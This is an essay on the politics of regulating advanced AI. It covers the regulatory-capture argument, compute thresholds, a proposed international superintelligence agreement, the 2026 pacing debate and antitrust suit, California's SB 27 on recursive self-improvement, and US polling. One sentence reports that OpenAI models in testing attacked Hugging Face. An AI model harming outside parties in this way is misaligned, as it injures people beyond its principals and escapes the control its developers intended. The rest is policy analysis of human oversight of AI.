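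The lobbying groups are similarly mixed. The American Innovators Network, which a16z and the start-up investor Y Combinator have backed since 2025, lobbies state legislatures on behalf of young companies. NetChoice, which supported New Hampshire's right-to-compute bill in 2026, has Google, Meta and Amazon among its members. The Semiconductor Industry Association has led the objections to chip tracking. The venture firm a16z also gives heavily to a super PAC.

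### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen's explanation of why large companies ask for regulation comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, who described an alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Baptists wanted to ban liquor sales because they thought drinking was sinful. Bootleggers wanted the ban because it closed their legal competitors. Applied to AI, the argument is that the rules will end in regulatory capture:

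1. Safety rules have sincere supporters, who fear a disaster, and self-interested ones, who would profit from the rules.
2. Much of the cost of complying is fixed, so it weighs more on a small company than on a large one.
3. The leading laboratories therefore gain from the rules, because start-ups and open-source developers can't keep up.
4. The companies are better at lobbying than the sincere supporters, so the final law suits the companies.

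Supporters of AI regulation have mixed motives, and so do its opponents. Among the opponents, open-source programmers are the "Baptists", who act on principle, and the "bootleggers", who stand to profit, include investors in start-ups and companies that sell chips. Andreessen concedes that exposing motives isn't enough and that one must still consider the arguments on their merits.

There is good evidence that fixed costs can hurt small companies. After the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, the economists Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and that the market for those suppliers became more concentrated, to Google's benefit. Janssen and colleagues estimated that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and that new arrivals fell by half. Andreessen's example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress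 passed after the financial crisis, and he points out that the biggest banks are now much bigger. That is weaker evidence, because the largest banks fought much of the law, it imposed heavier duties on them than on small banks, and small banks had been disappearing since the 1980s.

### Who pays under a compute threshold

Compute thresholds exempt nearly all small companies, whereas the GDPR applies even to a two-person app company, so the claim that leading laboratories gain from the thresholds is hard to defend. California's SB 53 also has a revenue test, so a new laboratory with billions from investors but few customers would escape the law's most extensive duties, even if its model were as powerful as Anthropic's. The EU's threshold has no revenue test. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, from about a dozen developers. One developer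 was Mistral, a French company that was far smaller than its American rivals and had lobbied against the European rules. It is probably the best real example of a challenger burdened by a threshold.

The estimated cost of reporting is small. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed detailed rules for the reports Biden's order required, but the rules never took effect. The bureau expected at most 15 companies to file and estimated the work at about 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each. At $200 an hour, that is about $67,000 per company, less than a thousandth of the cost of a $100 million training run. Testing models and securing their weights cost far more, but the leading laboratories would do some of that anyway.

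A policy to "regulate use, not development" can cost start-ups more than rules on development would. The EU's AI Act classes software for hiring or lending as "high-risk" whatever its size, and a study for the European Commission estimated that a company without a quality-management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. That would burden a ten-person company much more than any compute threshold now in force. Andreessen Horowitz also dislikes rules like the EU's, because it wants courts to enforce existing law after somebody has been harmed.

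Start-ups could still lose indirectly. If a rule persuaded a large developer to stop publishing weights, every small company that built on them would have to find a substitute. Established companies could also help write the technical standards. A law requiring a published safety policy would change little for a laboratory that already has one, but its competitors would have to catch up. David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". If Anthropic does gain in this way, it gains mainly over large companies like Meta and SpaceXAI rather than over start-ups.

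If thresholds simply protected the largest companies, one would expect those companies to support them. Their record is mixed.

| Rule | Large companies in favor | Large companies against |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Elon Musk of xAI; Anthropic leaned in favor after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | Anthropic | Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed | Meta refused to sign |
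| GAIN AI Act (2025), a bill to give American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips | Microsoft, Amazon | Nvidia |

The GAIN AI Act is a good example of bootlegging, because Microsoft and Amazon compete with Chinese buyers for Nvidia's chips, but SB 1047 is not, because three of the companies it was meant to regulate tried to stop it. Those companies may have hoped for a milder federal law that would override state laws, which would be another kind of capture. The closest thing to Andreessen's cartel was Altman's proposal to the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models. Two years later, Altman told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". The capture argument is much stronger against licensing than against reporting requirements, because a license that officials can refuse protects existing companies from new competitors.

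### The slowdown and the antitrust suit

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

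The charge of capture returned immediately, and not only from accelerationists. Karpf (2026), who favors regulation, noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. A slowdown tends to preserve the leader's position. That can't explain why the companies trailing Anthropic agreed, but cost might. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. If every laboratory slows together, each can spend less without falling behind.

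Stock prices the following Monday gave this theory weak support. Alphabet and Microsoft rose while Nvidia fell, as the theory would predict (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls*). But this was only one morning's trading, and Meta also rose, although it had not joined the call.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown the next day. He argued that laboratories have a strong incentive to make their models safe because customers won't want AI agents that disobey them, and he said Meta had delayed its own agent over safety concerns without asking others to do the same. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said a company should pause if its product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can". The incentive Zuckerberg describes is real, but it covers only harm that customers notice and care about. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face that summer were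 still in testing and had no customers, and the victim was another company.

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they claim that the companies agreed to slow down, which would reduce the value of subscriptions. They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to a July staff statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself and all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

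The plaintiffs must first prove an agreement. American courts do not infer one just because competitors behave alike, and four executives who endorse an idea in public have not necessarily promised each other anything. Damages will also be hard to show, because the plaintiffs sued only six days after the essay. But if they prove an agreement, safety will be a poor defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The justices held that a group of competitors may not decide for itself that competition is bad for the public.

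Amodei had anticipated the problem and, in his essay, asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin the work, a statement that was presumably useful to the plaintiffs' lawyers.

The suit creates a problem for anyone who wants less regulation. Antitrust law restricts private agreements among competitors but generally protects their right to lobby for a law, even one that limits competition. The legally safest way for the laboratories to slow down together is therefore to persuade the government to require it, which is the outcome Andreessen warned about. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer is not an accelerationist, and he said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among the companies control its safety.

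### Where the camp divides

Export controls divide those who want America to beat China in AI from the companies that sell chips there. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that if Nvidia can't sell to China, developers there will buy from Huawei and build their software around its chips. That may be true in the long run, but each chip Nvidia sells also gives a Chinese laboratory more computing power now. Nvidia has a commercial reason to argue that the long-run effect is larger, but an accelerationist who says America must win the race should at least want to know whether it is.

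Closed and open laboratories disagree about what counts as free competition, and both can present their position as pro-market. Meta and start-ups see open weights as the best protection against a cartel. Anthropic sees industrial-scale distillation as a way for rivals to avoid the cost of developing their own models.

Conservatives are also divided. Libertarians would abandon chip export controls, while Republican senators like Tom Cotton and Jim Banks want to tighten them. The White House has sided with each side in turn. Vice President JD Vance said AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. President Trump rejected the laboratories' request two days after Amodei's essay and posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also took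 credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

Accelerationists could welcome the refusal to regulate. But e/acc's founders warned in 2022 that top-down control fails when the person at the top is corrupt or badly informed. A president who stops companies at his own discretion is a clearer example of such control than a published threshold that applies to everyone.

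## The case for regulating AI through compute

A government that wants to oversee advanced AI needs something it can find and count. Developers make models from data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy or send abroad in minutes. Compute requires machines that fill warehouses, so supporters of regulation have mostly started with compute.

### Why compute

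Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), a group of 19 researchers that included OpenAI staff, set out the argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They identified four properties that make compute easier to govern than data or algorithms:

- Officials can detect it, because a frontier training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power and cooling.
- Suppliers can withhold it, because a chip is a physical object that only one owner can hold at a time.
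- Officials and companies can count it, both in chips and in operations.
- It comes from very few suppliers.

Large AI clusters are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An H100, with its share of the server and the cooling, draws about as much as an average American home, so a cluster of 100,000 uses as much as all the homes in a medium-sized city. The supply chain is even harder to hide because it depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that TSMC needs for the most advanced chips.

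Governments can use these properties to learn who is building what, to direct chips toward projects they favor, or to stop people who break the rules. Biden's reporting order served the first purpose, and export controls serve the last. The researchers also warned that careless rules could invade privacy and concentrate power. They recommended exempting ordinary computing and small AI projects, so their case for regulation already included the exemption that defenders of open computing want.

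Some parts of the argument have held up better than others. The supply chain is still concentrated, but withholding chips has proved difficult because smugglers move them and Chinese companies have rented them in other countries. Compute is easy to measure for the company that owns the machines, but much harder for anyone else.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, though they accept the objection that a large number of operations isn't dangerous in itself. They argue that regulators should use training compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then decide what the developer must do based on tests of the model itself.

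Compute suits that limited purpose because a developer can estimate it at little cost before training starts, when there is no model to test. Compute also rises with spending, so a company that crosses a high threshold can usually afford to meet the duties that follow.

A compute threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. A developer may use 10^25 FLOP to train a poor model, while a much smaller model trained on viral genomes may be dangerous, which is why Biden's order set a lower threshold for biological data. Testing a harmless model takes some of the company's time and money, but a dangerous model that the threshold misses may be released without anyone examining it. That difference is a reason to set the threshold low, but a low threshold also covers the small developers whom supporters promise to leave alone.

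This defense works only for rules under which crossing a threshold leads to further scrutiny. Under a compute cap or a ban on large training runs, the threshold is itself the limit, and no later test can correct its errors. Supporters of those measures need another argument, usually that nobody can yet test reliably for the dangers that matter most.

### A few laboratories or everyone

Supporters of compute rules hold two different positions, which their opponents often treat as one. The narrow position is that a few laboratories should report, test or slow down their largest projects, with no new rules for anyone else. The broad position is that governments should limit AI training worldwide because any developer could cause a catastrophe.

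*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early version of the broad position, proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The fullest version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI that is substantially better than people at every mental task. The researchers think that building it with present methods could well cause human extinction, and that even a 10% chance would justify a halt lasting decades if necessary.

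The agreement would begin with the United States and China, which would pressure other countries to join. The researchers think a halt by one country would achieve little, because they estimate that if American companies paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The limits on training would be as follows, with costs estimated at three dollars an hour for an H100 running at a realistic speed.

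| Training compute | Rule under the proposed agreement | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to $21,000 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Official approval and monitoring | $21,000 to $2.1 million |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | Above $2.1 million |

The prohibition would begin at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU only adds duties. It would have stopped the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models. Even the approval requirement would affect many university laboratories and small companies, since a $21,000 training run is within an ordinary research budget.

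### What the agreement would ask of owners

The proposal would also bar anyone from keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously at a realistic speed, that many chips would pass the approval threshold in about 18 days but would take about five years to reach the prohibited level. An owner below the hardware limit therefore could not quickly train a banned model in secret.

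The limit would hardly affect gamers, since it is equivalent to nearly fifty RTX 4090 cards under the performance formula in American export rules. A home server with eight H100s would also be legal, although its owner would need approval for any training run longer than about five weeks. A university laboratory with three such servers in one room would exceed the limit and have to put them under official monitoring, which at first would mean giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips.

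Governments would also look for chips that people already own. They would trace sales, require owners to report their chips, watch for unusual power use, reward informants and use their intelligence agencies. Some machine-learning research would become illegal, because better algorithms would otherwise let small clusters do what the agreement forbids. The researchers expect that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work, and officials would interview them to check that they weren't doing restricted research. If a country refused to comply, members could impose sanctions, then escalate to other ways of disrupting its AI projects.

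Defenders of open computing are right that this directly conflicts with their principle. Under the agreement, an owner who had harmed nobody would need official permission to use lawful property for some kinds of calculation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the system, and they suggest narrow legal powers and joint control by several countries. They also argue that the present course is worse, because a private company might build a superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This argument is persuasive only to someone who already expects superintelligence fairly soon. One precedent they cite is the American government's existing extensive surveillance, which seems unlikely to reassure anyone who dislikes it.

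Their argument against waiting is better. Governments that act before anyone has trained a dangerous model can control training and leave everyday use of AI mostly free. Once such a model exists, they must also control who runs it, which would be much more intrusive. But this argument applies only for a limited time. In late 2025, the researchers thought the agreement would probably be sufficient if countries adopted it soon, and they accept that the political will did not exist.

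A more modest version of the broad goal has reached Congress. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet department to police the AI industry, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

### Laboratories that want to slow down

In 2026, the narrow position changed from requiring the leading laboratories to report on their work to requiring them to do some of it more slowly. Much of the pressure came from inside the industry. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the American government for the means to slow AI if necessary.

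The employees know the systems well and have little to gain financially from a slowdown, so their statement deserves some weight. It is weaker evidence of what most laboratory staff think, because the signers were self-selected. They also asked for the ability to slow development, which is a smaller request than an immediate limit.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei followed his September essay with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment work. The company had also paused the release of new frontier models to the general public until it improved its filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.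 Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller research projects continued.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which studies how fast AI may develop, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A delay by one company achieves little while its competitors and its own smaller experiments continue. The estimate is useful to supporters of a legal limit because it suggests that voluntary pacing fails even when a leading company tries it.

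### What SB 27 would do

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would impose similar measures by law. State Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park, introduced it on December 7, 2026. Its sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. The bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same work faster. Becker fears that AI capabilities could then grow too fast for people to control.

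The main limits apply only to a "very large frontier developer". According to Lifland and colleagues of the AI Futures Project, who have advised the Secure AI Project on the bill, this is a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the previous 12 months, counting both computing and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest but did not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

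The first limit caps the share of a company's compute that it may devote to frontier research. This share includes training, experiments and AI agents that do research, so the bill would cover some inference as well as training. Legislators have not yet chosen the percentage. At 40%, a company with a million chips of equal power could use 400,000 for research and would have to use the rest for other purposes, such as serving customers or safety work.

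A cap on the share of compute does not limit the total. If the company bought another million chips to serve customers, it could use 800,000 for research and still comply. The cap would also restrict a laboratory with few customers the most, since most of its computing would be research. A rival with a popular chatbot might already be under the limit. This may be one reason the pseudonymous AI commentator Roon had mixed feelings about SB 27. In *RTFB*, a detailed reading of the California bills, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Roon worried about fractional compute caps but supported some other provisions.

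The second limit is a delay before a company may use a new model for AI research. During the delay, the company may keep training and evaluating the model, serve it to customers, and run it for safety and security. It may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it designs or trains frontier systems. The delay restarts whenever the model's weights change, so a company that updated a model every week would have to keep an older, unchanged version for its research. This rule covers models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The length of the delay is also blank in the bill.

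The delay is meant to slow the feedback loop in which each generation of AI helps to design the next. If designing a generation takes two months, for instance, a one-month wait before each new model can begin work lengthens the cycle to three months. The cap takes effect sooner, because it reduces how much research a company can do even when people are still doing most of it.

Developers would also have to publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities and on how they divide computing between risk reduction, research and customers. The reports would include employee surveys, with questions about how much AI speeds up their work. These surveys could give outsiders information about recursive self-improvement that they rarely get now, although employees would know that their answers might lead to stricter limits on their employer.

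### Powers, penalties and dates

The California Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. It could also slow development in other ways or require that a minimum share of compute go to risk reduction. Mowshowitz thinks the bill could lead to full limits on the speed of development and even absolute limits on capabilities.

Andreessen and other accelerationists fear such powers, so the restraints matter. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the office would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options before acting. These requirements resemble a mild version of the right-to-compute test.

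Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, which has no criminal penalties. A court could order a company to comply and fine it, for each day of each violation, up to $1 million or a percentage of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. The bill also leaves this percentage blank. At $1 million a day, a violation that lasted all year would cost $365 million, about a third of the research budget of the smallest company covered. A larger company might pay the fine and carry on, so whether the penalty deters anyone will depend largely on the percentage.

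| Date | What would begin |
|---|---|
| April 1, 2027 | The cap on research compute and the delay for new models |
| July 2027 | The emergency office's power to impose other limits |
| October 1, 2028 | Compulsory independent verification of the monthly reports |

The April date is very ambitious. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California laws usually take effect the following January. A bill that must start sooner generally needs an urgency clause and a two-thirds vote. The legislature's main work for the session begins only on January 4, which leaves less than three months to fill in the blanks, hold hearings and win that vote.

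### What its supporters would change

Lifland and colleagues hope SB 27 will pass but criticize it severely. Their main complaint is that the delay and the cap cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so a company could move its AI research to models just below that threshold. Because training methods keep improving, a new model below the threshold may be better than the older, larger models the company could use after a delay of several months. They recommend removing or revising this exemption.

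That change need not affect anyone outside the largest laboratories. The bill could still apply only to companies with more than $1 billion in research spending, but cover every model they use to develop frontier systems. A hobbyist or start-up using a model of the same size would remain exempt. The definition of those companies also needs attention. Only research on models above 10^25 FLOP counts toward the $1 billion, so a laboratory might fall outside the law by shifting enough work to smaller models.

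Another gap would be harder to close. A large laboratory could sell a new model to a start-up, which could use it for AI research without a cap or a delay. The laboratory might then obtain the results through a partnership or a purchase. Legislators could ban the laboratory from using such results, but it would be hard to prove where an idea came from. They could also restrict the start-up, but the bill would then apply to more than five companies.

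The clearest weakness is how late verification starts. Becker publicly stresses independent checks on the reports, but companies would not need them until 18 months after the cap begins, and Lifland and colleagues say the regulator would have no power to audit before then. In the meantime, the state would rely on figures from companies with billions of dollars at stake. Each company could also choose how to measure operations, so one that owned several types of chip could count them in whichever way made its research share look smallest, or assign particular chips to research for the same reason.

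The group's other main fear is that the bill will come too late. One of its forecasters gives May 2027 as the median date for an AI that is better than any human AI researcher, and the others expect it later that year. If they are right, the cap might begin only a few weeks before the event it is supposed to delay. The group hopes the bill could gain about a year, but describes that hope as quite optimistic.

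Weakening the verification rules to save time would be a mistake. A compute cap that nobody can check mostly restrains honest companies and gives an advantage to any company that cheats. The legislature could begin with the reports and outside audits, which would also give it the figures it needs to choose a sensible percentage. But a real limit would then start later, which the bill's strongest supporters consider the greater danger.

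### How supporters answer the objectors

Supporters of the narrow proposals have tried to exempt almost everyone who might object. SB 27 uses a spending test and a high compute threshold, and SB 53 reserves its fullest duties for developers that meet both revenue and compute thresholds. California State Assembly analysts described SB 53 as a light-touch measure that relies on transparency from the largest developers. Amodei likewise proposed exempting weaker models from mandatory testing. Even the broad agreement exempts narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

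These exemptions should reassure anyone who fears for a home computer or a small business today, but they give less assurance about later laws. AB 1, another California bill introduced on December 7, would set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of SB 53's, according to Mowshowitz. It would also place state-assigned evaluators inside large laboratories and allow the state to order a model shut down.

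Mowshowitz answers the charge of regulatory capture by pointing out that SB 27 would restrict OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, putting them at a disadvantage. The argument is persuasive for start-ups, since a smaller rival could do unlimited research until it met both tests. It applies less to competition among the largest companies, where a share-based cap could favor those with the most customers. Some employees of the companies the bill would restrict still welcomed it, including Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI.

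Supporters also use some of their opponents' language. Becker said that "we will not win the AI race" by building a system that people cannot understand or control, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). He was using the accelerationists' favorite argument to support limits. His office's website describes the bill as "AI pacing legislation to protect consumers", while CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) used the more familiar phrase "speed limits". Supporters could also point to a National Security Agency warning, issued the week before, that AI might threaten some forms of encryption.

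Talk of human control probably reaches more voters than talk of FLOP, and the changed political setting also seems to have helped. Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra have both expressed support for new AI measures, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). That support did not amount to an endorsement of SB 27.

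The language about winning does not solve the problem of China, because a California law cannot slow a laboratory in Beijing. If the bill gained a year, and Scher and colleagues were right that a Chinese company could catch up with a paused American frontier in six months, the American lead would be gone before the year ended. The loss might be smaller because the bill would slow American laboratories without stopping them. Supporters can reply that the delay gives Washington and Beijing time to negotiate, but that argument depends on the negotiations succeeding.

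That hope also gives opponents some reason to call SB 27 a first step toward broader restrictions, since some of its supporters openly want those. Lifland and colleagues want the bill to buy time for a more durable slowdown, and one plan they name is the agreement that would monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s. California legislators introduced SB 11 on the same day as SB 27. Mowshowitz describes SB 11 as an outright moratorium, and it is apparently the temporary moratorium on self-improving AI mentioned in KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Still, a legislator can vote for SB 27 and against everything broader, and many probably would.

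## What the public wants, and the opposition to data centers

Opinion polls mostly favor the supporters of bills like SB 27. In late September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. Of these, 64% called it too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) called it too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

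Other pollsters found even fewer people who want AI to move faster. In February, Pew offered a "not sure" option, and 63% still answered "too quickly" while 2% answered "too slowly" (Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In a late May poll for The Economist, YouGov (2026) put the "too slowly" share at 1%. These results suggest that a very small part of the public shares the accelerationists' view.

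Poll questions that mention rules are better evidence of support for regulation, because someone can think AI is moving too fast and still not want the government involved. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted in September, 86% of adults favored requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows AI development, and 9% were against it. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% chose to stop work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down.

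A 2024 Pew question came closest to measuring a backlash against regulation. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reports that 58% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, nearly three times the substantial minority (21%) who thought it had gone too far.

The objectors have more company when they doubt that the government is competent to regulate AI. In a Fox News poll from early 2026, 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to do it properly, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. But Quinnipiac also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so these doubts don't translate into support for leaving the companies alone. Gallup found in 2025 that 97% wanted some rules for AI safety,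 while only 54% wanted the government to write them and 53% wanted companies to write them together. (People could choose both.)

### How wording and sponsors change the answers

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys that recruited people at random. He left out opt-in polls, which anyone can join, because they can be very inaccurate. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew asked a random sample the same question, 3% agreed.

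All five surveys found more negative than positive views of AI, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the answers offered. In June, Pew included a middle option, which 37% chose, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. An October survey by Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post had no middle option, and 57% called AI bad for society while 42% called it good, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). The negative share was only five points higher in the Ipsos survey than in Pew's, but the positive share was more than four times as high.

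Wording can even reverse the pattern by age. In June the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, asked likely voters whether AI made them more excited or more concerned. Concern rose with age, from 41% of those under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. In the ABC survey, younger people were more negative, with 65% of those under 30 calling AI bad for society, against 53% of those 40 and over. Some young people may be excited by AI and still think it is bad for society. The institute also used an opt-in panel, so the difference could come partly from who answered.

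Advocacy groups' polls tend to produce the answers the groups hope for. In its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), Demand Progress asked whether people could soon use AI in dangerous ways, giving weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples, and 63% agreed. It then asked whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. The examples in the first question probably made respondents more willing to agree to the second.

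The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is more careful, since it pairs most policies with an alternative and publishes every question. Voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. Support for federal oversight varied with the wording, but was at least 59% in all eight versions. Voters preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Much of the apparent support for a ban therefore comes from people who would rather have mandatory standards.

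Supporters of a pause like to cite a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. The firm asked likely voters about the plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI development until a new regulator is in place and to ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. The institute's results suggest that many respondents who supported the plan would switch to mandatory standards if the pollster offered that option.

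Opponents of regulation can also word poll questions to favor their side. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute found that clear majorities of Californians supported SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% for it and 46% against. In its question, the Chamber warned voters that small start-ups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars and that companies might leave the state. The bill's compute and cost thresholds would have exempted nearly all such start-ups.

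### What people think of compute rules

Pollsters have seldom asked about compute rules themselves, with export controls the main exception. In the Reagan survey, 57% backed strict limits on chip sales to China. The AI Policy Institute found that 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported controls on exporting AI software and hardware to adversaries, though the word "adversaries" presumably raised support. The nearest result on licensing is that 68% of the institute's sample preferred a formal review of AI, like the one for new drugs, to a lighter approach.

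Poll questions about compute caps, location checks on chips or the publication of model weights are very hard to find. The institute's most popular item, a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, drew 86% agreement but didn't specify how the switch would work. It might be a company cutting off access to its model, an electrician cutting the power, or hardware that stops a chip against its owner's wishes. Defenders of open computing object mainly to the hardware version, and the poll doesn't measure how many people agree with them.

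A pollster could test how much support for an off switch depends on wording by asking half of a sample about an "off switch" and the other half about letting the government disable a chip in someone else's machine. Much lower support in the second group would mean that the open-computing objection appeals to far more people than have heard of it. Few people know what a FLOP is, so answers about a compute threshold would depend even more on how it was explained. A fair question would have to include both whom the threshold covers and whom it exempts.

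American opinion on AI is also not representative of the rest of the world. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* places the United States among the more pessimistic countries. Most Americans considered AI's current effect on society mixed, but 35% called it negative and only 10% positive. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. As Gault (2026) reported in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, Gallup found that worry was greater in wealthy countries where many people use AI daily, and called this the "Paradox of the Worried West". Governments negotiating a worldwide compute cap would therefore face quite different public pressure at home.

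### Opinions and priorities

In May 2026, 77% of registered voters told Fox News that federal action on AI regulation was extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But AI carries less political weight when people have to choose between issues. In September, Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked Americans to name priorities for the president and Congress. Only 16% named AI, compared with 60% for inflation and the cost of living and 44% for jobs and the economy. The AI figure was rising fast, though, from 7% in December (Boudreau, 2026, *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*).

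A politician who votes against a popular AI safety bill may therefore lose few votes over it. Small groups that care intensely, including companies with billions of dollars at stake, can have more influence than a large majority that votes mostly on other issues. Data centers are different because they connect AI to the cost of living, voters' top issue.

### The movement against data centers

Residents complain most often about electricity bills. A utility that expects a large new customer may build power plants and transmission lines, and unless regulators make that customer pay for them, everyone else on the network shares the cost. In Navigator's September poll, 44% named energy use and higher utility costs among their main concerns, 38% named water, which many data centers evaporate for cooling, and 24% named secrecy and the lack of a say for residents. Noise from fans and backup generators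 matters most to the people who live nearby.

Companies answer that data centers bring jobs, and Meta has run advertisements in state capitols saying so, according to Gizmodo. Building a data center employs many people, but running one takes far fewer. Opponents add that the machines inside may eventually replace workers elsewhere.

How much opposition a pollster finds depends on the date and the question.

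| Poll | Choice offered | Opposed to a local data center |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator, December 2025 | Support or oppose | 32% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Support or oppose | 65% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban, or data centers with no AI rules | 57% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban, or data centers with AI guardrails | 38% |
| Navigator, September 2026 | Support or oppose | 58% |

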